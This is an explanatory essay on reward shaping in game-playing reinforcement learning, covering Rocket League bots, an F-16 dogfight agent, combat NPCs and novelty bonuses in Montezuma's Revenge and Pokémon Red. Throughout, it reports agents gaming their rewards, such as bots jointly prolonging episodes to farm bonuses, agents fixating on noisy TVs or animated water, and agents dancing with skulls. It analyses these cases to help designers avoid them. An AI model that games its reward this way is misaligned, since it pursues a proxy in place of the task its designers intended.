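Designers can also teach movement in a separate stage of training. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained players for two-against-two matches. Each player controls a humanoid body with 56 movable joints and chooses a new action every 30 milliseconds, or 1,500 times in a 45-second match. An untrained player has to learn to stand before it can learn to score. Both players on a team receive a reward when the ball goes through the opponents' goal.

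Training had three stages. First, the players learned to imitate recordings of human movement, such as running and turning. The researchers compressed the results into a single network that turns a general intention to move into commands for the joints. Next, the players practised football drills, and the researchers compressed those results into reusable skills. Finally, the players played full matches using the movement network from the first stage, while training encouraged them to stay close to the skills from the drills.

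The football players were rewarded for imitating a recording only in the first stage. They could still use the running they learned there during a match, but repeating the recorded run no longer earned a reward, whereas the bicycle's bonus was still available on every lap. The players learned to get up after falls, dribble around opponents and pass to teammates, and their play became more coordinated over time.

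Training in separate stages can still misdirect the players, because the drills determine which skills they bring into a match, and those skills may not suit it. Liu and colleagues therefore let the players keep improving their behaviour during match training instead of restricting them to a fixed set of moves.

### Two movement bonuses that cancelled out

The designer of a combat game may want characters to approach an enemy at some times and back away at others. Nair and Karim (2026), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, trained squads of five characters to fight a single stronger opponent in a square arena, 30 units on a side. Every surviving character earned 5 when the squad won. A character also earned 0.5 for each hit and lost 1 if it died. At every step it received 0.001 for being alive, plus a proximity bonus of

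0.01 × (1 − d / 42.43)

where d is its distance from the opponent and 42.43 is the length of the arena's diagonal. The bonus is almost 0.01 beside the opponent and zero in the opposite corner.

One squad trained with four tactics: surround, attack, flank and retreat. At the start of each episode, the training program picked a tactic at random and added a bonus for following it. For retreat, the bonus grew with distance from the opponent. Nair and Karim found that, at its original size, it could cancel the proximity bonus completely. A retreat bonus of 0.01 × d / 42.43 would do so exactly, since

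0.01 × (1 − d / 42.43) + 0.01 × d / 42.43 = 0.01

at every distance. A character would then earn the same wherever it stood, and only the rewards for hitting and winning would give it a reason to approach.

One of the training opponents also backed away from the nearest character and struck only when one came within reach. It was faster than the squad, moving at 5 units per second against the squad's 4. When the squad's tactic was to retreat, both sides withdrew and did not fight.

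The squad trained against three opponents, one after another, for a million steps each. The evasive opponent was second, and about 600,000 steps into training against it, the squad's total reward collapsed.

That collapse does not look like ordinary farming. A squad that had learned to collect bonuses without fighting should have kept its total reward high, as the circling agent did in the key-and-door puzzle. Nair and Karim think the squad still received bonuses in episodes without fighting, and that this corrupted what it was learning. Their explanation is plausible because a single network controlled all five characters under all four tactics, so a habit learned during retreats could spread to the other tactics.

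A character also received reward for standing apart, where the two distance bonuses cancelled and left it with 0.011 per step, including the bonus for staying alive. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Nair and Karim used, receiving that reward forever is worth 1.1. The reward of 5 for winning is worth less than that if the win is more than about 150 steps away. A typical episode for a comparison squad, which trained without tactics, lasted more than 1,000 steps. A distant win therefore added little to the value of fighting, though hits along the way could still make fighting the better choice.

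Nair and Karim halved the retreat bonus and stopped assigning the retreat tactic against opponents that might themselves retreat. With a coefficient of 0.005, the two distance bonuses add up to

0.01 − 0.005 × d / 42.43

so moving closer earns more again. A separate penalty applies within 8 units of the opponent. Under the retreat tactic, the best-paid position is therefore just outside that range, which is a reasonable place for a character that is meant to be retreating.

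The retrained squad completed all 3 million steps without another collapse. Nair and Karim made both changes and then did a single new run, so it is unclear which change solved the problem, or whether either would have been enough alone.

The proximity bonus by itself did not prevent fighting, since the comparison squad also received it and won 90% of its fights against the evasive opponent. That squad won only 8% of its fights against an opponent that charged straight at it, but Nair and Karim did not train a squad without the bonus, so their results do not show whether the bonus contributed to those losses.

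### Levels that require going back

Platform games such as *Super Mario* and *Sonic* mostly run from left to right, so the player's position is an obvious measure of progress. This measure becomes misleading when the player has to go back for something.

Take an invented level with an exit at column 100, worth 10 points. A closed gate blocks the way at column 60, and the switch that opens it is at column 35. A player standing at the gate must go back 25 columns, return to the gate and then cover the last 40 columns, which makes 90 moves. A designer could reward progress in at least three ways:

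- 0.1 for every column moved to the right, with no penalty for moving left.
- 0.1 for every column moved to the right, and −0.1 for every column moved to the left.
- 0.1 for every column the player reaches for the first time.

With a discount factor of 0.95 per move, the returns from the gate onward are:

| Bonus | Go back, then finish | Best way of staying near the gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 (standing still) |
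| Moving right, no penalty | 0.64 | 0.97 (moving back and forth) |
| Moving right, with a penalty for moving left | −0.81 | 0 (standing still) |
| New columns only | 0.24 | 0 (standing still) |

The first bonus has the same fault as the bicycle's, because the player can earn it repeatedly by moving back and forth. The penalty in the second removes that strategy, but it makes standing at the gate for the rest of the episode the best one. Going back to the switch brings 25 penalties immediately, while the rewards that make up for them come later and are discounted. The same penalty would do no harm in a level where the player never had to go back.

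At a discount factor of 0.99 per move, going back is the best strategy in all four cases. But a game may take several steps to move a character across one column. If it takes five, a discount factor of 0.99 per step is equivalent to about 0.95 per column, and the problem returns.

A potential-based version of the second bonus would avoid this problem. If the potential is 0.1 × column and is set to zero when the episode ends, going back and finishing is again better than standing still by 0.10, the same margin as without a bonus. But the early steps to the left still earn negative rewards, so the agent may take a long time to discover that they are worthwhile.

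The third bonus doesn't penalize the agent for going back or reward it for covering the same ground again. To predict the bonus, the agent needs some record of how far right it has been, since the same step to the right earns 0.1 the first time and nothing the second. The bonus also doesn't indicate that the switch exists, so the agent has to wander back 25 columns without any reward before it can find out what opens the gate.

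## What do agents learn when they are paid for facing an enemy or the ball?

Agents rewarded for facing a target learn to face it, but whether they go on to score depends on what else they are rewarded for. A program can measure the angle to the target at every step, and a player usually has to face an enemy before shooting it. An untrained agent can therefore learn from turning toward the target by chance, long before its first hit. However, it can also keep earning the reward by facing the target without ever firing.

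If scoring stops the bonuses, an agent's best strategy can be to keep facing the target and never score. Suppose a duel ends with the first kill, which earns K, while facing the enemy earns f per step. An agent that fires at once gets K + f. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that faces the enemy forever gets a discounted total of 100f, which is more if f exceeds K/99, or about 1% of the value of a kill. If a new enemy appears after every kill, the agent can keep facing enemies and shooting them, so it no longer has to choose between the two rewards.

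A potential-based bonus would reward an agent for turning toward the target rather than for continuing to face it. If the potential is the cosine of the angle to the target, it is 0 when the agent stands side-on and 1 when it faces the target. With a discount factor of 0.99, turning from side-on to face the target gives a bonus of 0.99, and each further step spent facing it gives −0.01. An agent that makes this turn and then faces the target forever gets a discounted total bonus of exactly zero. The designers of the agents below mostly rewarded facing the target itself.

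### Bonuses for Rocket League bots

Rocket League is football played with cars that can jump and fly. Many hobbyists train bots for it with RLGym, a free toolkit. RLGym's official tutorial, *Training an Agent*, is a shortened version of a community guide by Zealan, who created the simulator in which the bots train. The guide includes a recipe for the earliest stage of training, before the bot can hit the ball.

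| Reward | Value | Weight in the early recipe | Weight in the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the ball | Depends on the angle between the car's nose and the ball, at most 1 | 1 | none |
| Speed toward the ball | Car's speed toward the ball ÷ top car speed, or 0 if moving away | 5 | 0.01 |
| Ball's speed toward the goal | Ball's speed toward the opponent's goal ÷ top ball speed, or 0 if moving away | none | 0.1 |
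| Being airborne | 1 off the ground, 0 on it | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Touching the ball | 1 per touch | 50 | none |
| Scoring a goal | 1 per goal | none | 10 |

The first four are per-step bonuses. The learning algorithm rescales all rewards, so only the ratios within a column matter. *Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Hyperparameters in the 3D Game Rocket League* (Critch, 2023) describes the toolkit's facing bonus as a reward scaled by the angle between the car's nose and the ball. The calculations below use the cosine of that angle, a natural choice of scale, which is 1 when the car faces the ball, 0 when it is side-on and −1 when it faces directly away.

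Like the bicycle's bonus, the speed bonus has no penalty for moving away. Zealan left the penalty out because good play often requires driving away from the ball. In Zealan's tests, this version worked better than the toolkit's default, which does penalize moving away. A car could still collect the bonus repeatedly by driving past the ball, turning round and coming back, but it could earn another 50 by hitting the ball on the way.

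### Comparing per-step and event bonuses

The early recipe appears to value a touch 50 times as highly as facing the ball. But the simulation runs at 120 ticks a second and the bot chooses an action every 8 ticks, which makes 15 decisions a second. Perfect facing therefore earns 15 points a second and matches a touch after 3.3 seconds. In general,

seconds needed to match one event = event reward ÷ (per-step reward × decisions per second)

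The decision rate matters as much as the weights. If the bot chose an action every 4 ticks, 1.7 seconds of facing the ball would earn it as much reward as one touch, even with both weights unchanged.

By the same calculation, the tutorial's bonuses are unequal. An agent would earn as much as it gets for a goal in 6.7 seconds if the ball flew toward the goal at top speed, and in 67 seconds if its car drove toward the ball at top speed. It would have to stay airborne for 333 seconds to earn the same amount, which is longer than the tutorial's 300-second limit on an episode.

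The facing bonus gives the bot no reason to park, even though a parked car facing the ball needs only 3.3 seconds to earn as much as a touch. The parked car earns 1 point per step. A car driving at the ball at half its top speed earns the same point plus 2.5 for speed, and then 50 for the touch. The touch doesn't end the episode, so the bot loses nothing by making it. The guide's default settings also end an episode after 10 seconds without a touch, which limits a parked car to 150 points, the value of three touches.

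Goals are different because they end the episode. For a bot that is learning to score, Zealan suggests a weight of about 20 for a goal and 0.1 for facing the ball. At a discount factor of 0.99, facing the ball forever is worth 10, half as much as a goal scored immediately. At 0.995, it is worth 20, the same as the goal.

### What one bot builder observed

Zealan's guide describes how bots behaved under many of these bonuses. Its descriptions are a practitioner's observations, and it doesn't give results from matching bots trained without each bonus.

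The early recipe includes the facing bonus to stop bots from driving backward at the ball. The speed bonus alone can't do this because it ignores which way the car points. With both bonuses, reversing toward the ball at half speed earns 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 per step, while driving forward at the same speed earns 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. If turning around takes a second in which the car earns nothing, the car gives up about 22 points and recovers them after 0.75 seconds of driving forward. The facing bonus can therefore correct the backward driving with a fifth of the speed bonus's weight.

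Bots trained only to reach the ball also stopped jumping. Driving is easier than controlling a car in the air, and a bot that stops jumping rarely starts again. The small airborne bonus is meant to keep bots jumping. Zealan found that doubling the number of jump actions available to the bot also worked, apparently well enough to make the bonus unnecessary. An untrained bot picks actions at random, so the extra jump actions make it jump more often without any change to the reward.

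The touch bonus helped bots find the ball, but once they could, they kept collecting it by pushing the ball along instead of shooting. The bonus is meant to reward separate events, but continuous contact can register as a touch at every step. At a weight of 50, that would earn 750 points a second. Zealan's remedy is to cut the weight once the bot can hit the ball, and then to scale the reward by how much the touch changes the ball's velocity, so that a gentle push earns almost nothing.

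A bonus for touching the ball high up had a similar flaw. Zealan wanted bots to fly up to the ball, but they usually learned to hit it high off the wall, which is easier. The revised bonus is the smaller of two fractions, the ball's height divided by the ceiling height and the car's time in the air divided by 1.75 seconds. For a ball at 80% of ceiling height, a car with its wheels on the wall now gets 0 instead of 0.8, and a car that has been airborne for 0.7 seconds gets 0.4.

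Bots can also learn to hoard boost, the fuel that makes a car accelerate and fly, if the bonus for keeping it has too high a weight. Zealan rewards them at every step for the square root of the fraction left in the tank, so the first half of the tank is worth 0.71 and the second half only 0.29. As with the facing bonus, the agent can earn this one by keeping an advantage instead of using it.

The early recipe has no reward for goals. Zealan argues that before a bot can hit the ball, goals are mostly accidents, and rewarding them adds noise that slows learning. Zealan trained one bot to the level of Element, an established learned bot, without ever rewarding a goal, so the other bonuses were evidently a good enough proxy to produce strong play. But without a second bot trained on the same bonuses plus a goal reward, we can't tell whether leaving goals out did any harm.

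Total reward is a poor measure of these bots' progress. According to Zealan, it rises steeply at first, then flattens or falls as the bots learn to score, because goals end episodes and leave less time to collect bonuses. A designer who kept the version with the highest total might keep one that rarely scores. Zealan recommends playing the current bot against an older version to measure progress.

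Bots trained with bonuses still played well. According to the project page for *Necto*, a community-built bot, its successor Nexto plays at about Grand Champion 1, within the top 1% of human players in each of three match sizes. Zealan describes Nexto's rewards as general and gentle, and thinks its style of dribbling and flicking the ball shows what bots learn when designers specify little.

### When both players collect the bonus

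Sometimes both opponents farm a bonus. Raman, Chillale and colleagues (2025), in *RL2*, trained Rocket League agents in three stages. They first rewarded the agents only for facing, touching and moving toward the ball, then for the ball's speed and direction toward the goal, and finally for putting pressure on the opponent. The agents learned to score, but in some episodes both just kept touching the ball.

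The episode ended only when someone scored or when 30 seconds passed without a touch. At 15 decisions a second, a single touch keeps the episode going for up to 450 more steps, all of which can earn bonuses. A goal would end those bonuses for both players. Raman and colleagues classify the behaviour as reward hacking, and the episode rules make that explanation convincing, though they do not report how often it happened.

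One way to remove the players' incentive to prolong the episode together is to subtract each player's reward from the other's. If both collect 10 points by tapping the ball, each ends up with 0. Zealan reports that every good bot they have seen used such zero-sum rewards at least in part, but advises against making every reward zero-sum. A reward should be zero-sum only if the opponent should try to prevent the rewarded behavior. Subtracting the opponent's bonus for being airborne, for example, would mostly add noise.

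Raman and colleagues also found that training on all the rewards at once tended to be faster, while training in stages was more stable. They give no figures for the difference.

Critch compared two sets of bonuses more directly. One agent received bonuses for its speed toward the ball and the ball's speed toward the goal. The other received bonuses based on its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal. Both were also rewarded for events such as goals, and each trained for about 30 hours. The distance agent spun around less and scored slightly more often during training. But in later test matches, both agents often stayed in almost the same spot, sometimes for up to an hour of game time.

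A distance bonus could encourage a car to park near the ball, where it keeps earning the bonus. That doesn't explain why the speed agent also got stuck, since a stationary car earns nothing for speed. Critch suggests that learning had settled on a poor solution that small changes couldn't improve. The comparison is weak evidence about orientation because each agent was trained only once and neither received a facing bonus.

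Designers can also do without these bonuses by starting the agent close to a scoring chance. *On the Verge of Solving Rocket League using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used separate tasks for saving and scoring. The goalkeeper started each episode in the centre of the goal with a shot already on its way, and the striker started with the ball moving slowly near the goal. Each received +1 for success and no other reward. This makes a first success by chance much more likely, but the agent practises only one part of the game.

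### Pointing a fighter plane at its opponent

In a dogfight, pointing at the enemy can be almost the same as scoring. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built for simulated duels between F-16 fighters, in a competition run by the US military's research agency. A plane automatically damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a 2°-wide cone extending from the plane's nose.

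The nose must therefore point within 1° of the opponent. A plane pointing in a random direction would manage this about once in 13,000 tries, even at the right distance. Pope and colleagues added rewards for the approach, including a penalty for the track angle θ, the angle between the plane's nose and the opponent:

r = −(θ/180)^λ

Pointing straight at the opponent earns 0 and pointing directly away earns −1. The exponent λ controls how much the reward changes with each degree at different angles. When λ is 1, every degree counts equally. Two of the agent's policies used 4/9, which puts more weight on the last few degrees. Turning from 90° to 81° then improves the reward by 0.03 per step, while turning from 10° to 1° improves it by 0.18.

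Because this is a penalty, the agent can't build up a positive total by holding the pose. But a penalty at every step can give the agent an incentive to end the dogfight early, for example by crashing. The reward also included a penalty of up to 4 per step for flying too low, which works against that incentive.

The agent had three policies for flying the plane and a fourth, the selector, that chose among them ten times a second. Two of the flying policies were "shooters", which received the angle penalty whichever side they attacked from. They learned to attack from every direction, including head-on, where the opponent can also fire back. The third, called Control Zone, was meant to get behind the opponent and stay there. It earned up to 1 per step for pointing at the opponent from behind and lost 1 per step when it was in front, whichever way it pointed. The policies learned different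 tactics because their rewards treated orientation differently.

Unlike the angle penalty, the Control Zone bonus is positive, and the agent can keep collecting it. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Pope and colleagues used, following the opponent forever with the nose pointed at it earns a discounted total of 100, leaving the other terms aside. Firing from the same position adds up to 3 per step but eventually ends the fight, so it is the better choice only if the kill takes at least 29 steps, or 0.58 seconds. A policy trained on this reward could therefore prefer following an opponent to killing it quickly.

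The selector's reward limited that risk. It added at most 5 per step when the opponent was in the agent's firing zone and subtracted at most 5 when the agent was in the opponent's. The angle penalty was never more than 1. Pope and colleagues chose these proportions to keep the selector's strategy close to the competition's scoring while giving it a reward to learn from between shots.

The training reward and the score didn't match exactly. At 800 feet, the simulator's damage rate is 88% of its maximum, but the training reward for a shot is under 2% of its full value. An agent that learned this reward perfectly would still pass up some of the most damaging shots. The gap may exist because Pope and colleagues wanted to discourage the plane from overshooting its target.

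Pope and colleagues trained three late versions of the selector, one on the firing rewards alone and two with the angle and altitude penalties added. This comparison is the closest thing to an ablation. Each version fought 100 duels against each of three opponents: an early version of the agent and the two shooter policies, one more cautious than the other. The table gives wins minus losses.

| Selector's reward | Early version | Cautious shooter | Aggressive shooter | Total |
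|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rewards only | 43 | 12 | 36 | 91 |
| With penalties, 3 days of training | 46 | 36 | 37 | 119 |
| With penalties, 4 days of training | 47 | 43 | 36 | 126 |

The selectors with penalties did better overall, but almost all of the difference came from one opponent, the cautious shooter. Against it, the selector without penalties won 38 duels, lost 26 and drew 36, while the two with penalties each won about 60 and drew about 20. The penalties may have helped turn draws into wins, as a reward for lining up a shot should.

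However, the versions also had different starting positions and may have trained for different lengths of time, and the altitude penalty could account for some of the gain. Results varied considerably even between similar selectors. In another pair, one extra day of training raised the total by 18 points, from 116 to 134. The gap of 28 to 35 points is larger, but it isn't strong evidence about the angle penalty on its own.

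The version that entered the competition used both penalties. It finished second overall and beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, partly by taking aggressive shots head-on and from the side. The two shooter policies had learned to attack from those directions while being rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any position.

### Aiming in shooters

Few if any published experiments in shooters and fighting games train the same agent with and without a bonus for facing an enemy. Researchers have more often rewarded the results of good aim. Lample and Chaplot, for example, rewarded their Doom agent for kills but describe no reward for aiming.

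Glavin and Madden (2018), in *Learning to Shoot in First Person Shooter Games by Stabilizing Actions*, rewarded a bot for the damage it caused. The delay between firing and hitting made it hard to tell which action deserved credit, so they updated the bot's estimates after each shooting encounter. They also gave more reward to actions that led to several successive hits. The bot earns nothing for tracking an enemy or improving its aim until its shots cause damage.

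*Adaptive Shooting for Bots in First Person Shooter Games Using Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made that first hit easier by building aim into the actions. The bot could choose to shoot at the opponent's current location, to one side of it, or at a particular height. One action used the game's own targeting to keep shooting at the opponent as it moved. The reward again depended on damage. Because the actions already pointed the gun near an enemy, the bot could learn which kind of shot worked without a separate reward for facing the right way.

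## What do agents learn when they are paid for exploring?

Agents rewarded for exploring learn to look for whatever is new by their bonus's measure. This can lead them to points they would otherwise never find, because new rooms and levels often hold rewards. It can also keep them in front of rippling water if every ripple counts as new.

Novelty bonuses should fade as the agent explores, unlike bonuses for moving or facing a target. An agent gets a large bonus for its first visit to a room and almost none for its thousandth, so once it has seen everything, it should have only the score left to pursue. Whether this happens depends on how the designer measures novelty.

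### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

bonus = β / √N(s)

With β at 0.05, the first visit earns 0.05, the hundredth 0.005 and the ten-thousandth 0.0005. Some researchers divide by N(s) instead of its square root, which makes the bonus shrink faster. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no method relying on a bonus that shrinks this fast can guarantee near-optimal learning.

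Counting works well in a small grid puzzle. On a game screen with thousands of pixels, though, exactly the same picture rarely appears twice, so nearly every screen would count as new. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimate a "pseudo-count". They train a model that gives each screen a probability, based on the screens the agent has seen so far. Let p be a screen's probability before the model trains on it, and p′ its probability just afterward. If the model were simply counting, p would be N/n and p′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens seen. Solving for N gives

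N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

For example, if p is 2/100 and p′ is 3/101, the count is 2. Seeing a familiar screen again hardly changes the model, so p′ is close to p and the count is high. A screen the agent has never seen can still have a count above zero if it resembles screens it has seen.

The pseudo-count keeps growing only if the model learns less and less from each new screen, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) also notes. If each sighting instead always closed 1% of the gap between the screen's probability and 1, a screen that makes up 10% of what the agent sees would have a pseudo-count of about 10, and at β = 0.05 a bonus of about 0.016, whether the agent had seen it a thousand times or a million.

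### Predicting the next state

A designer can also measure novelty by how badly the agent predicts the results of its own actions. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, did this with three neural networks:

- An encoder turns each screen s into a shorter list of numbers, φ(s), called its features.
- An inverse model receives the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them.
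- A forward model receives the features of the current screen and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next screen, s′.

The bonus is the forward model's error, with η setting its size:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖²

The inverse model determines what the features contain, although it doesn't produce the bonus itself. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. A model that predicted every pixel would keep making errors about the leaves, and the agent would keep earning a bonus for watching them. But the leaves don't help the inverse model predict the agent's action, so the encoder isn't trained to include them in the features.

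Pathak and colleagues tested an exploration bonus in a nine-room Doom map where the only score was +1 for reaching a vest. When agents started 270 steps away by the shortest route, those without the bonus never learned to reach the vest, while those with it succeeded every time. Agents with the bonus still succeeded when white noise covered 40% of the picture, but agents rewarded for errors in predicting pixels struggled. When the researchers replaced the bonus with random numbers, no agents reached the vest, so extra reward alone did not explain the improvement.

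The bonus fades as the forward model learns what each action leads to, unless the result is random. Suppose an action sets one feature to 0 or 1 with equal chance. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 either way, so the agent earns 0.125η on every try no matter how long it trains.

### Predicting a fixed random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed this source of error by changing what the agent has to predict. They created a neural network f with random weights and never trained it. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the difference between the two:

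bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The output of f has no meaning in itself, but the same screen always produces the same output, so the copying network doesn't have to predict anything random. Its predictions are accurate on screens like those it has trained on and inaccurate on others. Burda and colleagues checked this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the copying network mostly on zeros and added different amounts of another digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new examples of it.

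But this bonus fades only for screens that the agent reaches often, so a supply of screens that never repeat could keep it high indefinitely.

Burda and colleagues also let the return from the bonus continue into the next game after "game over", while the return from the score stops there as usual. They argue that the agent would otherwise become too cautious to try a risky jump toward an unseen room, because dying would end all future bonuses. They didn't extend the score in the same way because the agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

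The agent therefore learns separate estimates for the score and the bonus, each with its own discount factor. Raising the score's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results. A reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value at 0.99 and about 61% at 0.999. Raising the bonus's discount factor as well made results worse.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers long used the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the main test of these methods. The player moves through rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure, and the first level alone has 24 rooms. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

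Bellemare and colleagues' agent, with a bonus based on pseudo-counts, learned to travel through 15 rooms. One of its runs consistently scored 6,600 points. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero. Two years later, Burda and colleagues compared agents with and without a bonus:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Agent with a bonus for next-state error | 400 |
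| Agent with a bonus for error on a fixed random network | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

The random-network bonus therefore raised the score by about 5,700 points, while the next-state bonus lowered it by about 2,100. The two bonuses differed only in what the network had to predict. Scores on this game vary widely between runs, partly because an early choice, such as leaving the first room by the left or the right, can decide much of what follows. But the gap between the two bonuses is large, and the low score with the next-state bonus has a specific cause, described below.

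OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes the random-network agent as the first to beat the average human on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In one longer run, the agent visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and reached 17,500 points.

The agent rarely passed the level because it had to save keys. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To have enough keys for those two, the agent must leave two easier doors closed and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for seeing the last room was too small and too distant to teach the agent to save keys. The bonus helped with immediate choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not with plans for the whole level.

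*BYOL-Explore* (2022), a later method that also rewards prediction errors, outperformed both the random-network bonus and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest. Researchers have also turned to much longer games, including *Pokémon Red* and NetHack.

### Learning to play without the score

Some agents learned to play reasonably well when novelty was their only reward. Agents trained on the random-network bonus alone reached 6,700 points in their best games of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They needed keys to open doors and see new rooms, so they picked up points as they explored. But they didn't keep scoring consistently, because collecting the same key stops being new.

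Pathak and colleagues' agent crossed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to parts of the level it could already predict.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, found the same effect in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the pattern grows more complicated and harder to predict, while losing all lives brings back the familiar full wall. The agent therefore kept the ball in play, which also scores points. When they trained both players in *Pong* on novelty alone, neither had a reason to win the point rather than keep the ball in play, and the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

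An agent trained only on a bonus can be left with nothing to learn from when the bonus fades. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Mario's first level and then on the third, using only the bonus both times. On the third level, it soon reached a point it couldn't pass. Everything before that point was familiar, so the bonus fell almost to zero and the agent's play got worse, with its average distance dropping from 319 to 98. An agent that also receives the score can still pursue points at that stage, provided it has already found some.

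### The noisy TV

The best-known problem with novelty bonuses comes from a thought experiment. An agent rewarded for seeing what it can't predict should never stop watching a television that shows random static.

For their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, starting in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It scored +1 for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else. Agents without a bonus did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received a bonus for errors in predicting the next state typically learned to reach the goal every time.

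The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, according to learning curves that average three runs each. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training went on long enough.

This television also defeats the protection that Pathak and colleagues built in. Their features leave out white noise that the agent can't influence, because it doesn't help the inverse model guess the agent's action. But a changed channel reveals that the agent has just pressed the button, so the features include the television picture, and the forward model can't predict which channel will come next. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control.

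One early remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Random channels never become easier to predict, so an agent would earn nothing by watching them. Burda and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to use at scale. Agents rewarded according to visit counts also reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but most games have too many different screens to count. A later section covers methods that limit the bonus's influence instead.

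In the maze study, Burda and colleagues wrote that they had not seen this problem in ordinary games, which is why they had to build a maze for it. They found it in *Montezuma's Revenge* a few months later. The agent with the next-state bonus, which averaged 400 points, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game repeated the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Near a doorway, the agent therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the other room. Because the two rooms look completely different, each crossing produced a large error that training could not remove.

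### Dancing with skulls

The random-network bonus prevented this behaviour but led to another, which Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges.

They suggest that the agent rarely experiences such moments because they are hard to reach and survive. The copying network has had little training on them, so its error stays high. The way they treat "game over" may also contribute, because dying doesn't end the agent's return from the bonus. By that point the agent expects few further points from the current game, so it loses little by risking death.

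The behaviour probably lost the agent few points directly, since it began after the agent had collected the points it could get. The agent might have found more if it had spent that time elsewhere, but nobody measured this. Its average score was still more than three times that of the agent without a bonus.

### Watching the water in Pokémon Red

*Pokémon Red* is a 1996 role-playing game in which the player walks from town to town, trains creatures and fights the leaders of local gyms. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play it and published a widely watched video about the project in 2023. In an account that Dharna and colleagues quote, Whidden describes the novelty bonus he tried first. The program stored shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

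The bonus quickly taught the agent to leave its starting room and go outside. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, with animated water, flowers and people walking around. Suppose the water and the flowers each have four animation frames, and two people can each stand on any of ten squares. The agent could then see 4 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 1,600 different screens from a single spot. It could keep finding new screens there for a long time, while the next town was a long walk away.

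Dharna and colleagues treat this as a case of the noisy TV problem. It differs slightly, though, because the agent earned its bonus for screens missing from a collection, not for prediction errors. The agent would have earned bonuses even from an animation it could predict perfectly, until it had seen every combination.

Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a screen to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. Walking into a new area still counted because it changes most of the picture, but moving water changes too little of it. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map, but according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, it had not found the second gym after 50,000 hours of play.

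### How much should new ground be worth?

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) rewarded new map squares instead of new screens, so that animations would not earn rewards. The agent, which Whidden helped design, received a reward of 0.005 for each square it visited for the first time in an episode. It also received 2 for completing an event, such as winning an important battle, and bonuses for healing its creatures and raising their levels.

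They then removed the exploration bonus or multiplied it by ten, and trained five agents on each version. The game has no running score, so they counted how many of seven milestones each agent completed. The milestones cover roughly the first fifth of the game. The figures below come from each version's best point during training.

| Version | Milestones (of 7) | Beat the first gym leader | Reached the second gym's city | Squares visited |
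|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal exploration bonus | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 4,275 |
| No exploration bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 35 |
| Exploration bonus × 10 | 1.04 | 4% | 0% | 3,284 |
| Skilled human players | 7.00 | 100% | 100% | 1,997 |

Without the exploration bonus, the agent hardly left its starting point. With ten times the normal bonus, it explored almost exclusively and avoided battles and menus, because they use steps it could spend walking. An event was then worth only 40 new squares, instead of 400 at the normal weight, so an event that took more than 40 steps earned less than walking over new ground for the same time.

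The agent with the larger bonus also explored less. It visited about 1,000 fewer squares than the agent with the normal bonus, because it rarely beat the first gym leader and more of the map lies beyond that fight. Each completed event also lengthened the episode by 2,048 steps, so an agent that skipped events had less time to explore.

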